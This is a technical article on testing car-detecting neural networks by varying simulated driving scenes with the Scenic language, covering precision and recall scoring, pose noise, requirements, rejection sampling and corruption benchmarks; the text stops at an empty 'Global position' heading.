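# Varying a simulated driving scene to test the robustness of a perception model

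## Scenes, simulators and car detectors

Varying a simulated driving scene tests the software an automated car uses to recognise its surroundings. A tester starts with one scene in a driving simulator, often one on which the software made a mistake, and generates images in which a few features vary at random while the rest stay fixed. The tester then compares the software's scores on these images, mainly to find out which features the mistake depends on.

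*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines one such mistake. A car-detecting neural network was given a rendered image of a road with a single car on it, its rear to the camera at a slight angle, and detected three cars. There are many possible explanations. The network may handle this model or colour of car badly. Something in the background may resemble a car. The car may be too close to the camera or at an awkward angle. Or the mistake may depend on a chance arrangement of pixels that would vanish if the car were ten centimetres further left. One image is not enough to separate these explanations, because all of its features are present at once. Testing the network on further images of the same scene, each with one thing changed, can begin to separate them.

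### What a perception model returns

The network in this example is a perception model, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of what is around the car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules that starts with perception. The perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates the positions and velocities of other road users. A prediction module forecasts where those road users will be over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. Because the later modules rely on the perception module's output, detecting two cars that do not exist can affect how the car drives. Newer end-to-end designs train the modules together. Scene variation needs an intermediate output that a tester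 can score, so it applies most directly to systems whose perception model can be run by itself.

That output is usually a set of boxes. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers long treated driving perception as the task of fitting three-dimensional boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, and argues for a denser description of which space is occupied and which is free. The detector in the Scenic experiments, SqueezeDet, produces simpler output than either approach. It is a convolutional neural network (a type of network common in image recognition) that takes one camera image and draws flat rectangles on it, each with a category, such as "car", and a confidence score.

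### What a simulator supplies

Scoring such a detector requires the right answer for every image. People have to draw the correct boxes on photographs by hand, which is slow and expensive, and some situations, such as crashes, are hard or impossible to photograph in quantity. A driving simulator avoids both problems because it produces the image and the correct labels from the same description of a scene. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source simulator in which the user sets the type of road, the density of traffic and the time of day. The program assembles random scenes from a collection of graphics models, computes the image that a camera sensor would record, and labels every pixel.

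For finding the causes of a model's failures, control over the scene matters at least as much as automatic labels. In a simulator, the tester can change one value and render the scene again, whereas a photographer can hardly repaint a car and retake the same picture in the same light.

A simulated scene can be unrealistic even when its labels are exact. Fremont and colleagues rendered their images in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which does not give outside programs a map of its roads, so they reconstructed the roads from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. As a result, some cars landed on pavements or central reservations, and they removed those images by hand. More recent projects use simulators made for driving research. *ScenicRules* (2026) works with CARLA and MetaDrive, and *VAST* (2026) connects AWSIM to the Autoware driving software.

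### Scoring the boxes

A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one to the pixel, so the tester needs a rule for when it is close enough. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the same work, counts a predicted box as a detection of a real car when the IoU is above 0.5. A predicted box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by only a third of its width, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.5. A shift of a quarter of the width gives an IoU of 0.6, which is enough to pass.

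With this rule every image yields three counts. True positives (tp) are correct detections, false positives (fp) are predicted boxes that match no real car, and false negatives (fn) are real cars that the detector missed. Two scores follow:

precision = tp / (tp + fp)

recall = tp / (tp + fn)

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector found. The misread image has one real car and three predicted boxes, one of which is correct. So tp = 1, fp = 2 and fn = 0, which gives a precision of 1/3, or 33.3%, and a recall of 100%.

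The recall is perfect even though the output is wrong, because recall ignores invented cars. A detector that finds one of two cars and invents none would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. When an image contains only one car, recall can only be 0 or 100%. If the detector finds that car, precision is one divided by the number of boxes, which gives 100% for one box, 50% for two and 33.3% for three. Any change in the number of invented cars therefore changes the precision, and recall mainly shows whether the detector found the real car.

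For a whole test set, Fremont and colleagues compute precision and recall for each image and take the mean of each. This gives every image the same weight however many boxes the detector drew on it, so the result can differ from pooling all the boxes first. Suppose a detector draws one correct box on each of three one-car images and three boxes, one of them correct, on a fourth. The mean precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4, or 83.3%. Pooled, four of six boxes are correct, which is 66.7%. The mean also doesn't show how the errors are spread. With recall at 100%, a mean precision of 50% on one-car images could come from one false detection in every image, or from no errors in a quarter of the images and two false detections in each of the rest. This mean is different from the metric that detection researchers call average precision (AP), which summarises how precision changes as the detector's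 confidence threshold varies. Fremont and colleagues warn that AP is not an average of precision over images.

### Scenes and scenarios

Engineers of automated cars use "scene" and "scenario" as the safety standard ISO 21448 defines them. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard's definition of a scene as a "snapshot of the environment", including the scenery and everything that moves in it, and of a scenario as a description of how several scenes follow one another in time. For example, a scene might show a car standing at a junction, and a scenario might describe that car pulling out in front of another.

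Scenic, the programming language described in papers by Fremont and colleagues, uses "scene" in the same sense but gives "scenario" a different one. A scene in Scenic is a configuration of objects at one instant, with their positions, headings and other features. A scenario is a probability distribution over scenes and, where things move, over how they behave afterwards. For a detector that takes single images, time is irrelevant, so a scenario is just a description that many scenes satisfy, together with a rule for how likely each scene is. The nearest standard term is probably "scenario class", which Putze and colleagues define as a set of concrete scenarios that results from leaving a fixed group of characteristics open. Their experiments leave open only the motion of the vehicles and hold the road and the weather constant. Testing a single-image detector calls for nearly the opposite,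 because its results depend on how things look and where they are.

Engineers also sort scenarios into three established levels by how precisely they are specified. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) illustrates these levels with the speed of the ego car (the car under test, which carries the camera in the detector experiments). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the ego car drives at high speed on a straight road". A logical scenario has ranges, such as a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, sometimes with probabilities attached. A concrete scenario has exact values, such as 15 metres per second.

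### From one scene to a generic scenario

Fremont and colleagues arrange scenarios along a similar range, with a car's position as the example.

| Level | Example | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete scene | a car at 1.2 m × 4 m | nothing |
| Scene plus noise | a car near 1.2 m × 4 m | small shifts around the original |
| Structured scenario | a badly parked car | whatever the description leaves open |
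| Generic scenario | a car on the road | almost everything |

A tester can start at either end of this range. To work upwards, the tester takes a concrete scene and replaces its exact numbers with ranges or adds random noise to them. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025), traffic engineers also replaced the fixed values in concrete scenarios with parameter ranges, because they wanted to generalise from recorded traffic. Working upwards is the natural direction for a known failure, since the failure is itself a concrete scene.

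Working downwards means starting from a very general scenario and adding constraints. Some constraints are needed to make the images usable. Fremont and colleagues point out that if a program placed a dozen cars uniformly at random, many would face sideways or backwards and some would overlap. Further constraints then pick out a condition of interest. In one experiment they trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images of one to four cars facing roughly along the road, in all weathers and at all hours. On a generic test set of the same kind, it reached a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 92.6%. They then narrowed the scenario to particular conditions. Precision was 85.7% and recall 94.3% for sunny noons, compared with 72.8% and 92.8% for rainy midnights. On rainy midnights the network still found the cars about as often as on the generic set, but a larger share of its boxes was wrong. The researchers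 suspect that the training images contained too few rainy nights. Because the time of day and the weather changed together, this comparison cannot show whether darkness or rain lowered the precision.

Fremont and colleagues expect most of the practical value to come from scenarios in the middle of the range. A single scene produces only one result, while a generic scenario averages over so many conditions that it shows how often the detector fails but little about why. Bumper-to-bumper traffic, one of their examples of a structured scenario, is far broader than one scene with noise but still specific enough for a poor score to suggest why the detector fails.

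### What robustness means here

In these tests, a perception model is robust if its output stays correct when features irrelevant to the task change. For example, a car detector should still detect a car when its colour changes from grey to red. *DeepRoad* (2018) applied this idea to whole driving models. Adding heavy snow or hard rain to the image should leave a model's driving behaviour consistent with its behaviour in the original scene.

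When the car moves a metre to the left, the correct box moves too, so "the same output" for a detector should mean a steady score against the labels rather than an identical box. The detector must also be accurate, since one that returned three cars on every version of the misread image would be consistent but wrong each time.

In much research, robustness has a different meaning. In adversarial machine learning, an attacker (often the researcher) takes an image *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* to its pixel values that makes the network give a wrong answer on *x + δ*. The search often uses the network's gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error the most. A successful attack proves that the network fails on an image close to the original, but it does not show that a camera on a real road would ever record that image. The changed image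 may look no different to a person.

Varying a scene changes the description from which the simulator renders the image. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, write the rendering step as a function *γ* that turns a short list of features *m* into a picture *γ(m)*. In their example, *m* contains the car's sideways position, its distance and the contrast of the image, each given as a number between 0 and 1. Averaging the network's scores over random draws of *m* estimates how well it performs over the distribution used for the draws. A pixel attack looks for the worst case within a small distance of one image, so the two tests can easily disagree. Repainting a car changes thousands of pixels by far more than a pixel attack allows, so a network that withstands such attacks may still fail on a repainted car. A good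 average, however, can hide a rare variant on which the network fails badly, and it depends on which variants the tester made likely. But a low score points to something in the scene that an engineer can name and add to the training images. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of *Scenic*, describe their approach as complementary to most work on pixel attacks.

The method grew out of work at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues placed pictures of cars on road backgrounds and mapped the positions at which two detectors did badly. They cautioned that their findings held only for one car model on one background. Several of the same researchers then developed Scenic, a language for describing a whole scene, and what may vary in it, as a short program. They presented it in a technical report in April 2018 and at a programming-languages conference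 in 2019.

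## Writing a scene as a program that can vary

Fremont and colleagues print the Scenic program for the misread image in an appendix to their 2020 paper. It takes up eleven lines, the last of which is the single word `mutate`, and without that word it reproduces the original scene exactly. In the syntax of Scenic 3, the scene looks like this:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model

param time = 12 * 60
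param weather = 'EXTRASUNNY'

ego = new EgoCar at (-628.7878, -540.6067),
    facing -359.1691 deg

target = new Car at (-625.4444, -530.7654),
    facing 8.2872 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color (187/255, 162/255, 157/255)
```

The printed program omits the `model` line, which loads the definitions specific to *Grand Theft Auto V*. It also creates the cars without the word `new`, which became compulsory in version 3, according to the Scenic release notes. It adds the name `target` so that later lines can refer to the observed car, and it gives the colour as three numbers, where the original converts it with a helper function. Scenic 3 works in three dimensions, but its library for this game still treats cars as flat objects and sets their headings directly. According to the Scenic tutorial, that works only in 2D mode, so a tester would have to switch that mode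 on.

### What each line fixes

The two `param` lines set the time to noon, counted in minutes from midnight, and the weather to "extra sunny", one of the game's 14 weather types. Scenic passes the values of these global parameters to the simulator without interpreting them.

The next statement creates the camera car. `EgoCar` is a kind of car that always has the same model, and assigning it to the name `ego` makes it the viewpoint of the image. The phrase after `at` gives its position on the game's map in metres, and the phrase after `facing` gives its heading in degrees anticlockwise from north. A heading of −359.1691° is the same as 0.8309°, so the car points almost due north.

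The last statement creates the car that the detector mistook for three. The car has a position, a heading, a model (the Dominator, the game's version of an American muscle car) and a colour, pale grey with a little red. In Scenic, phrases such as `at`, `facing` and `with` are specifiers. They can appear in any order because the interpreter determines which properties depend on which and evaluates them accordingly.

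The coordinates say little by themselves, but subtracting one car's values from the other's gives the arrangement that the camera saw:

Δx = −625.4444 − (−628.7878) = 3.3434 m

Δy = −530.7654 − (−540.6067) = 9.8413 m

distance = √(3.3434² + 9.8413²) ≈ 10.4 m

relative heading = 8.2872° − 0.8309° ≈ 7.5°

Corrected for the camera car's slight turn, the observed car's position is 3.49 m to the right and 9.79 m ahead. Fremont and colleagues space the lanes 3.5 m apart in their program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, so the car was probably one lane over. The camera therefore captured more of its left side than 7.5° suggests. The line of sight from the camera car's centre to the observed car's centre runs about 19° to the right of north, and the observed car points about 8° to the left of north, so the two directions differ by 27°.

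Every property that the program leaves out takes a default value from the object's class, and for cars most of these defaults are random. The default position is a point drawn uniformly from the road, and the default heading is the direction of traffic at that point. Fremont and colleagues made the default model a uniform choice among 13. The default colour starts from one of nine base colours, weighted by a 2012 survey of how common they are on real cars, and the Scenic colour library then adds a little noise. A two-line program that creates an ego car and another car, with no specifiers, therefore describes a sensible random scene. The long program above is specific only because each of its lines overrides a default, and a tester can often make a property vary by deleting the line that sets it.

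### Opening one axis at a time

Fremont and colleagues print code for only one of their variations on this scene, the one that uses `mutate`. The fragments below for the other axes are reconstructions that follow the Scenic 3 documentation.

**Car model and colour.** Deleting the line `with color ...` gives every variant a colour from the default distribution, and deleting `with model ...` does the same for the model. A tester who wants a narrower choice can write the distribution out:

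```
target = new Car at (-625.4444, -530.7654),
    facing 8.2872 deg,
    with model Uniform(CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
                       CarModel.models['BUS']),
    with color (187/255, 162/255, 157/255)
```

Half of the draws from this program contain a bus. The bus has the same centre as the muscle car it replaces, because `at` sets the position of an object's centre. Its rear is therefore nearer to the camera by half the difference in length, so changing the vehicle type also changes the gap between the vehicles. To keep the gap constant, the tester can use `ahead of` with a point on the road, which places the middle of the vehicle's rear edge at that point whatever its length.

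**Global position.** Here the camera car moves to a random place on the map and the observed car keeps its place relative to it:

```
ego = new EgoCar

target = new Car offset by (3.49, 9.79),
    facing 7.46 deg relative to ego.heading,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color (187/255, 162/255, 157/255)
```

With no specifiers, `EgoCar` by default stands at a random point on the road, facing along it. `offset by` measures to the right and ahead of the ego car, which reproduces the arrangement worked out above. The scenario that produced the misread image let cars deviate from the direction of the road by up to 10°, but the camera car in this fragment has no deviation. Adding `with roadDeviation Range(-10, 10) deg` to its line would allow the same deviation.

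**Local position.** To move the observed car around the field of view while the camera still sees it from the same side, the tester fixes its angle to the line of sight and leaves its position open:

```
target = new Car visible,
    apparently facing 27 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color (187/255, 162/255, 157/255)
```

If the tester wrote `facing 8.2872 deg` instead, the car would always face the same compass direction, but the camera would see more of its side in some positions than in others.

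The line `param weather = Uniform('EXTRASUNNY', 'RAIN')` picks sunny or rainy weather at random for each scene. To generate a separate test set for each kind of weather, the tester can override this value on the command line, for example with `--param weather RAIN`, instead of editing the program.

None of these changes has to touch the original program. A new file can import the scene and vary it from outside, so that the exact reproduction of the failure stays intact:

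```
from originalScene import target
mutate target by 0.5
```

In Scenic, a random variable has one value per scene, even if several objects use it. After `wiggle = Range(-10, 10) deg`, two cars that both use `wiggle` turn by the same random angle. Writing `resample(wiggle)` for one of them draws a separate angle for that car.

### How `mutate` adds noise

For pose noise, `mutate` saves the tester from rewriting any coordinates. It adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to each coordinate and to the heading:

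x′ = x + a, where a has standard deviation s · σₚ

y′ = y + b, where b has standard deviation s · σₚ

h′ = h + c, where c has standard deviation s · σₕ

The scale s is 0 by default, so objects stay where they are until a `mutate` statement applies to them. The statement sets s to the number after `by`, or to 1 if the tester leaves it out. The other two factors, σₚ and σₕ, are properties of the object. Scenic's *Syntax Guide* gives a default σₚ of 1 m for each horizontal coordinate and 0 for height, and a default σₕ of 5° for turning left or right, with no noise in pitch or roll. The property for σₕ is named `orientationStdDev` there, while Scenic's *Statements Reference* uses the older name `headingStdDev`.

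A standard deviation of 1 m is fairly large for a car in a lane. About a third of draws shift a given coordinate by more than that, and about one in twenty shift it by more than 2 m. `mutate target by 0.5` halves both kinds of noise. A tester can also set the deviations separately. In this scene the camera faces almost due north, so adding `with positionStdDev (0, 1, 0)` to the observed car shifts it almost entirely toward or away from the camera.

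The program in the paper uses `mutate` with no name after it, which applies the statement to every object already created, including the camera car. Each car therefore gets its own random draws. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 m for each coordinate of the gap between the cars and about 7.1° for their relative heading. Turning the camera also shifts everything in the image. At a distance of 10.4 m, a 5° turn moves the observed car sideways in the camera's view by about 0.9 m. The turn also moves the background, which `mutate target` would not do.

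The bare statement has another side effect in this game. Fremont and colleagues describe the variation as noise in position, heading and colour, although their table of results labels it only as local position and orientation. The colour noise comes from the Scenic source code for the game's `Car` class, which attaches a colour mutator to every car. A difference between the detector's scores on the original and on these variants could therefore come partly from the paint. For pose noise alone, a tester can write the draws by hand:

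```
target = new Car at (Normal(-625.4444, 1),
                     Normal(-530.7654, 1)),
    facing Normal(8.2872, 5) deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color (187/255, 162/255, 157/255)
```

The two methods also differ in when they add the noise. `mutate` acts after the interpreter has worked out the whole scene. In the global-position program, `mutate ego` would shift the camera car but not the observed car, whose position was computed from the camera car's original position, so their arrangement would change. Noise written into the camera car's `at` specifier would shift both cars together and preserve their arrangement.

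### Requirements

Scenic uses requirements, which are conditions a finished scene must meet, to exclude overlapping cars and other senseless results of random placement. Some apply by default. Each object must lie inside its assigned region, which in these experiments is the road, and no two objects may overlap. Scenic 2 also required every object to be visible from the ego car. Scenic 3 dropped that general rule, but the game's `Car` class restores it so that every car appears in the image. In the 2020 version, an object counts as visible if any part of its bounding box falls within the viewer's range, which for these cars is a sector 80° wide and 30 m deep.

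A tester can add further conditions with the word `require`:

```
require (distance to target) < 12
```

This is a hard requirement, which every scene must satisfy. Writing `require[0.5]` instead makes it a soft requirement, which Scenic enforces only with probability 0.5. Fremont and colleagues suggest soft requirements for training sets that should represent some condition well, such as having a car driving on the right in at least 90% of the images.

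According to Scenic's documentation, a soft requirement holds with at least the stated probability. This guarantee depends on the sampler deciding once per scene whether to enforce the requirement and keeping that decision through every retry. Suppose a condition would hold in a share q of scenes without enforcement, and Scenic enforces it with probability p. With one decision per scene, the condition holds in a share p + (1 − p)q of the finished scenes, which is 60% when p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. If the sampler decided again after each failed attempt, the share would be q / (1 − p + pq), or only 33%, because attempts that enforce the condition would fail more often and so produce fewer of the finished scenes.

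Hard requirements also change the distribution, including the default ones that the tester didn't write. Scenic adds the noise, then checks the requirements and discards any scene that fails. Suppose the observed car can move only half a metre to the right before its side crosses the edge of the road, and has plenty of room on the left. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, about 31% of the draws put the car over the edge. The remaining shifts follow a normal curve cut off at 0.5 m to the right. Their mean is 0.51 m to the left of the original position, and their standard deviation is 0.70 m. It would therefore be inaccurate for the tester to report "normal noise of one metre around the failure".

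Requirements can also correlate features that the program varies independently. Near the edge of the road, a car turned at a large angle sticks out further than a straight one, so in the scenes that meet the requirements, cars closer to the edge tend to be turned less. Requirements can also change how often each car model appears, because a car's width and length depend on its model. If a narrow model fits in 90% of its draws and a wide one in 45%, the narrow model will appear in twice as many images even though the program chooses both equally often.

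The effect on global position is probably stronger. The observed car must be on the road, 3.49 m to the right of the camera car. A narrow road has no room for this, and on a wider one the camera car must keep well to the left. Although the program draws the camera car's position uniformly from all roads, the accepted images and their backgrounds therefore come disproportionately from wide ones. The Scenic tutorial has a similar scenario, in which an oncoming car must be 20 to 40 m ahead, so no position on a one-way street is valid.

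The variants are still useful despite these distortions. The accepted scenes have definite positions, models and colours, so a tester can plot those values to see which distribution the detector was actually tested on. The tester can also set the lower and upper bounds of `TruncatedNormal` in advance to keep the car well inside the road, so that the requirements reject few scenes.

### Rejection sampling and pruning

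The requirements are enforced by rejection sampling. The sampler runs the program to generate a scene, and if any requirement fails, it discards the whole scene and starts again. If a fraction *a* of scenes meets every requirement, the sampler needs 1/*a* attempts on average. In the road-edge example, *a* is 0.69, so the average is about 1.4 attempts.

Rejection sampling is simple and draws from exactly the distribution that the program and its requirements define, but it can be slow. When valid scenes are very rare, the sampler may need a huge number of draws, and when the requirements contradict each other it would never finish, so the Scenic implementation limits the number of attempts. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

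They reduced the number further by pruning, which removes positions that could never lead to a valid scene before the sampler draws any. The simplest method concerns an object whose position is uniform over some region R and which must lie wholly inside a region C, such as the road. If r is the shortest distance from the object's centre to the edge of its bounding box, the centre can never be closer than r to the boundary of C. So the sampler can draw from

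R ∩ erode(C, r)

where erode(C, r) is C with a strip of width r shaved off all round. For a car 2 m wide on a road 7 m wide, r is 1 m, and the method removes two sevenths of the candidate positions in one step.

Another method uses the direction of traffic. Scenic's map divides the roads into polygons, each with a single traffic direction. If a scenario calls for two cars facing each other within a distance M, the method discards the parts of each polygon that are more than M from any polygon with roughly opposite traffic. A similar test discards stretches of road too narrow for an arrangement of several cars, unless another polygon is near enough to hold the cars that don't fit. For scenes that move, the sampler can discard starting points from which a car could not reach a required place in time. For example, a car with a top speed of 12 m/s that must enter a junction within 10 seconds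 has to start within 120 m of it.

Pruning removes only impossible positions, so it does not change the distribution of accepted scenes. Fremont and colleagues report that it could cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. For the misread car, it would help mainly when varying global position, because the camera car is then placed uniformly over the road. Pose noise around a fixed point leaves no large region to prune, and usually needs few attempts anyway.

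To make these methods possible, the language doesn't let an `if` or a loop depend on a random value, except in the parts of a program that control moving objects. For example, a tester can't write "if the model is a bus, move it half a metre back", and must use specifiers, requirements or two separate programs instead.

### Other languages and newer tools

A tester could produce all these variants with an ordinary script that adds random numbers to a list of coordinates, but the script would need its own collision and road checks to match Scenic. Fremont and colleagues compare Scenic with several established ways of generating tests. Mutating existing examples, as fuzzing does in software testing, is easy but gives little control over the result. Grammars give more control but make it hard to enforce a property of the whole scene, such as the absence of collisions. Pure constraints can enforce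 such properties but are difficult to write. Scenic combines explicit construction with constraints.

They discuss two languages made for driving. Paracosm describes moving scenes in a reactive style, and has neither probability distributions nor declared constraints. The Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL), from the company Foretellix, has constraints and makes distributions optional. These comparisons come from the designers of a competing language, but the difference in distributions still matters for scene variation. ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry standard that grew out of M-SDL, expresses a range as a constraint. The writer declares a quantity such as a speed or a distance, uses the keyword `keep` to hold it between two limits, and lets the tool that runs the scenario choose a concrete value. That is enough for finding any failure within the limits, but an average score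 depends on how often each value occurs, so two tools that respect the same limits could produce different averages from the same file.

Scenic has changed since the experiment. Version 2 added moving objects and a driving library that lets one program run in several simulators, though a scene with fixed map coordinates still works only with the map it was written for. Version 3 added three-dimensional geometry. It checks collisions against the actual shapes of objects instead of their bounding boxes, and its visibility check accounts for one object hiding another. An old program may therefore produce different sets of accepted scenes in versions 2 and 3. Version 3 can also save a sampled scene as a short string of bytes and restore it later, so a tester can keep the exact variant on which a detector failed. Scenic can also let VerifAI, a separate tool that searches for failures, choose a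 scene's values.

Fremont and colleagues named the labour of writing programs as a problem for future work, and hoped for algorithms that would write or adapt them. Researchers have since used large language models to draft Scenic programs from written descriptions, including crash reports. A draft that runs may still describe the wrong scene, and changes between versions of Scenic make some mistakes hard to spot. One program in the appendix to the 2020 paper sets the time of day with `(8, 20) * 60`, which in version 1 meant a random time between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Since version 2, `(8, 20)` has been an ordinary Python pair, and multiplying it by 60 repeats it sixty times. Scenic doesn't interpret global parameters, so it wouldn't catch the error, and the simulator would receive 120 numbers as the time of day. The current form is `Range(8, 20) * 60`.

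## What noise, car model and global position change in the image

Varying one property in a Scenic program takes a line or two of code, but it usually changes several things in the image. If a bus replaces the muscle car, the new vehicle has a different shape, hides more of the background, casts a bigger shadow and needs a larger ground-truth bounding box. A lower score on the bus images shows that the vehicle model affects the detector's performance, but not which of these changes is responsible. To interpret the scores, a tester has to know what else changes when each property varies and how sensitive vision models are to those changes.

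### Pose noise

Suppose an image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 80°. The misread car is 9.79 m ahead of the camera car. At that depth, a sideways shift of one metre moves it by about 117 pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels:

f = 960 / tan 40° ≈ 1,144 pixels

shift = f × 1 m / 9.79 m ≈ 117 pixels

Moving the car a metre closer makes it about 11% wider and taller in the image. Shifts of about a metre are typical of Scenic's default noise, so most variants look different from the original. The car hides a different part of the background, the amount of its side that is visible changes, and the ground-truth bounding box changes in position and size.

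Pose noise tests whether an error depends on one exact arrangement. If the two false detections disappear in most variants, the cause probably involves the original position or angle. If they persist, the tester should check other possible causes, such as the car's model or the background. The default noise is too coarse to test whether the error comes from a chance alignment of pixels, but `mutate target by 0.01` reduces the standard deviation to one centimetre, which moves the car by about one pixel.

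A one-pixel shift in the image could plausibly cause an error. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, on photographs shifted by one pixel. As with a slight turn of the camera, one column of pixels left the picture and a new column entered on the other side. For about 7% of photographs, at least one such shift changed the label given by DINOv2, a large image model. A random one-pixel shift changed the label only 2.4% of the time.

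DINOv2's internal representation of the pictures was less stable than its labels. Shifman and Weiss used the representation to find each photograph's closest match among 1,300 images of the same class, and for about 38% of photographs, some one-pixel shift changed which image was closest. They did not test detectors or use driving images, so these percentages don't carry over to a car detector. But a detector may well have a similar weakness, since a false box scored barely above the confidence threshold will disappear if its score drops slightly.

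### Sensor noise, blur and weather corruptions

In work on cameras, "noise" usually means random error in the pixels. Researchers test its effects with corruption benchmarks, which degrade finished images. The objects don't move, so the ground-truth bounding boxes stay the same, and any loss of accuracy comes from the degraded image. Such a benchmark can't show whether a detector would fail if the car were somewhere else.

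*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) is a corruption benchmark built from ten clips filmed from inside a car in Michigan in April 2026. Each clip has 128 frames and lasts about 4.3 seconds. Aher applied 12 types of corruption to every clip at five levels of severity, which produced 600 corrupted clips. The types include fog, rain, snow, motion blur, poor focus, water or dirt on the lens, sensor noise, wrong exposure and JPEG compression. Level 1 is barely perceptible, while level 5 makes much of the scene hard to see. Every corrupted frame is aligned with its clean original pixel for pixel, so a researcher can attribute any difference in a model's output to the corruption.

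DRIVE-C has no labelled boxes, and Aher did not test a detector on it. The paper's only model predicts a "sensor health" score, which Aher calculates from the type and severity of the corruption. Its predictions correlated weakly with the correct scores overall (r = 0.34). The correlation was strong for underexposure (r = 0.77) but slightly negative for sensor noise (r = −0.16). These results show how well a model can recognise a degraded image, and a detector could react to the same corruptions quite differently.

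An older benchmark, nuScenes-C, does measure detection. It applies 20 types of corruption to a driving dataset, covering weather, sensor noise, motion blur and changes to individual objects. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Motion blur lowered its mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over object classes) from 74.9 to 73.8. The other detectors it was compared with scored between 11.06 and 67.21 under motion blur, though some of that spread may come from differences in their accuracy on clean data.

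One advantage of corruptions over pose noise is that a tester can order them from mild to severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four recent detectors steadily lost accuracy as most corruptions became more severe, although the images were everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. Pose noise has no such order, because a car moved two metres may be easier to detect than one moved half a metre.

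Researchers can also corrupt simulated images. *Safety2Drive* (2025) applies corruptions of medium severity to test a camera-based detector trained in the CARLA simulator. Snow seriously reduced the camera-based detector's accuracy in every type of traffic scenario, while a lidar-based detector generally lost less accuracy.

Rain in a simulator can change more of the image than rain in a corruption benchmark. Aher draws streaks over footage from sunny or cloudy days, which leaves the road dry and the sky unchanged. A simulator can also darken the sky, wet the road and add reflections. If a detector copes with the streaks but fails in the simulator's rain, the reflections or the poor light are more likely causes than the streaks.

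### Car model and colour

Changing the car model changes the car's shape, size and surface details, such as lights and windows. Size alone can affect the score, because the same pixel error lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. Suppose the detector draws a box of the correct size but places it 10 pixels too far to the right. If the box is 100 pixels wide, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, and the detection counts. If it is 25 pixels wide, the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43, and the same error is scored as both a missed car and a false detection.

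Changing a car's colour doesn't change its true box, but it does change how strongly the car contrasts with its surroundings. A grey car may be harder to distinguish from asphalt than from grass, so the effect of colour can depend on the location. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, each car model has a fixed mesh (the surface that defines its shape), and Fremont and colleagues could set only its overall colour. They could not give one model the lights of another, for example, so their tests can't separate the effect of such details from that of the car's shape.

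Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, found evidence that the car model matters. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the same game and tested it in four traffic situations. For each situation, they used standard learning methods to find combinations of scene features that predicted whether the detector's output for an image would be correct. They counted the output as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8. In an image with one car, a single false box lowers F1 to 0.67, so any error made the output incorrect.

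In one situation, a car stuck out over a striped traffic island, and the detector was wrong on 34.7% of the images. The learning methods linked the detector's errors to three conditions occurring together: the car was a Pranger (the game's park-ranger vehicle), it was within 8.84 m of the camera, and its map coordinate was below a certain value. Kim and colleagues then generated 500 new images that met all three conditions, and the detector was wrong on 87.2% of them. The result doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the car model, because the distance and the coordinate changed too.

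In a situation with four cars, the detector was right on 89.6% of the test images overall, but on 96.2% of those in which one particular car belonged to a group of eight models. The other six available models are a bus, two pickups and three large SUVs. Size or shape may therefore explain the difference, although the group of eight also included one SUV.

Studies with real images also suggest that detectors have more trouble with less common vehicles. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on photographs from clear days and tested them in fog, rain and snow and at night. Accuracy fell most on buses and was comparatively stable on cars. The training images contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses, so the shortage of buses is a plausible explanation. But the test images contained only 23 buses in fog and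 57 at night, which makes the bus scores uncertain.

Construction vehicles are rare too. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) tried several ways of selecting training images to improve the detection of rare objects. Average precision for construction vehicles was still only 8.5% to 9.4% in the variants it discusses. Rarity may not be the only reason, because the category covers vehicles as different as excavators and cement mixers, and many of them look like trucks.

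Some vehicles are common in one region but absent from the usual datasets. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAM3, a recent general-purpose model for outlining objects in images, failed on regionally distinctive emergency vehicles. The paper gives individual examples but no failure rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

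### Global position

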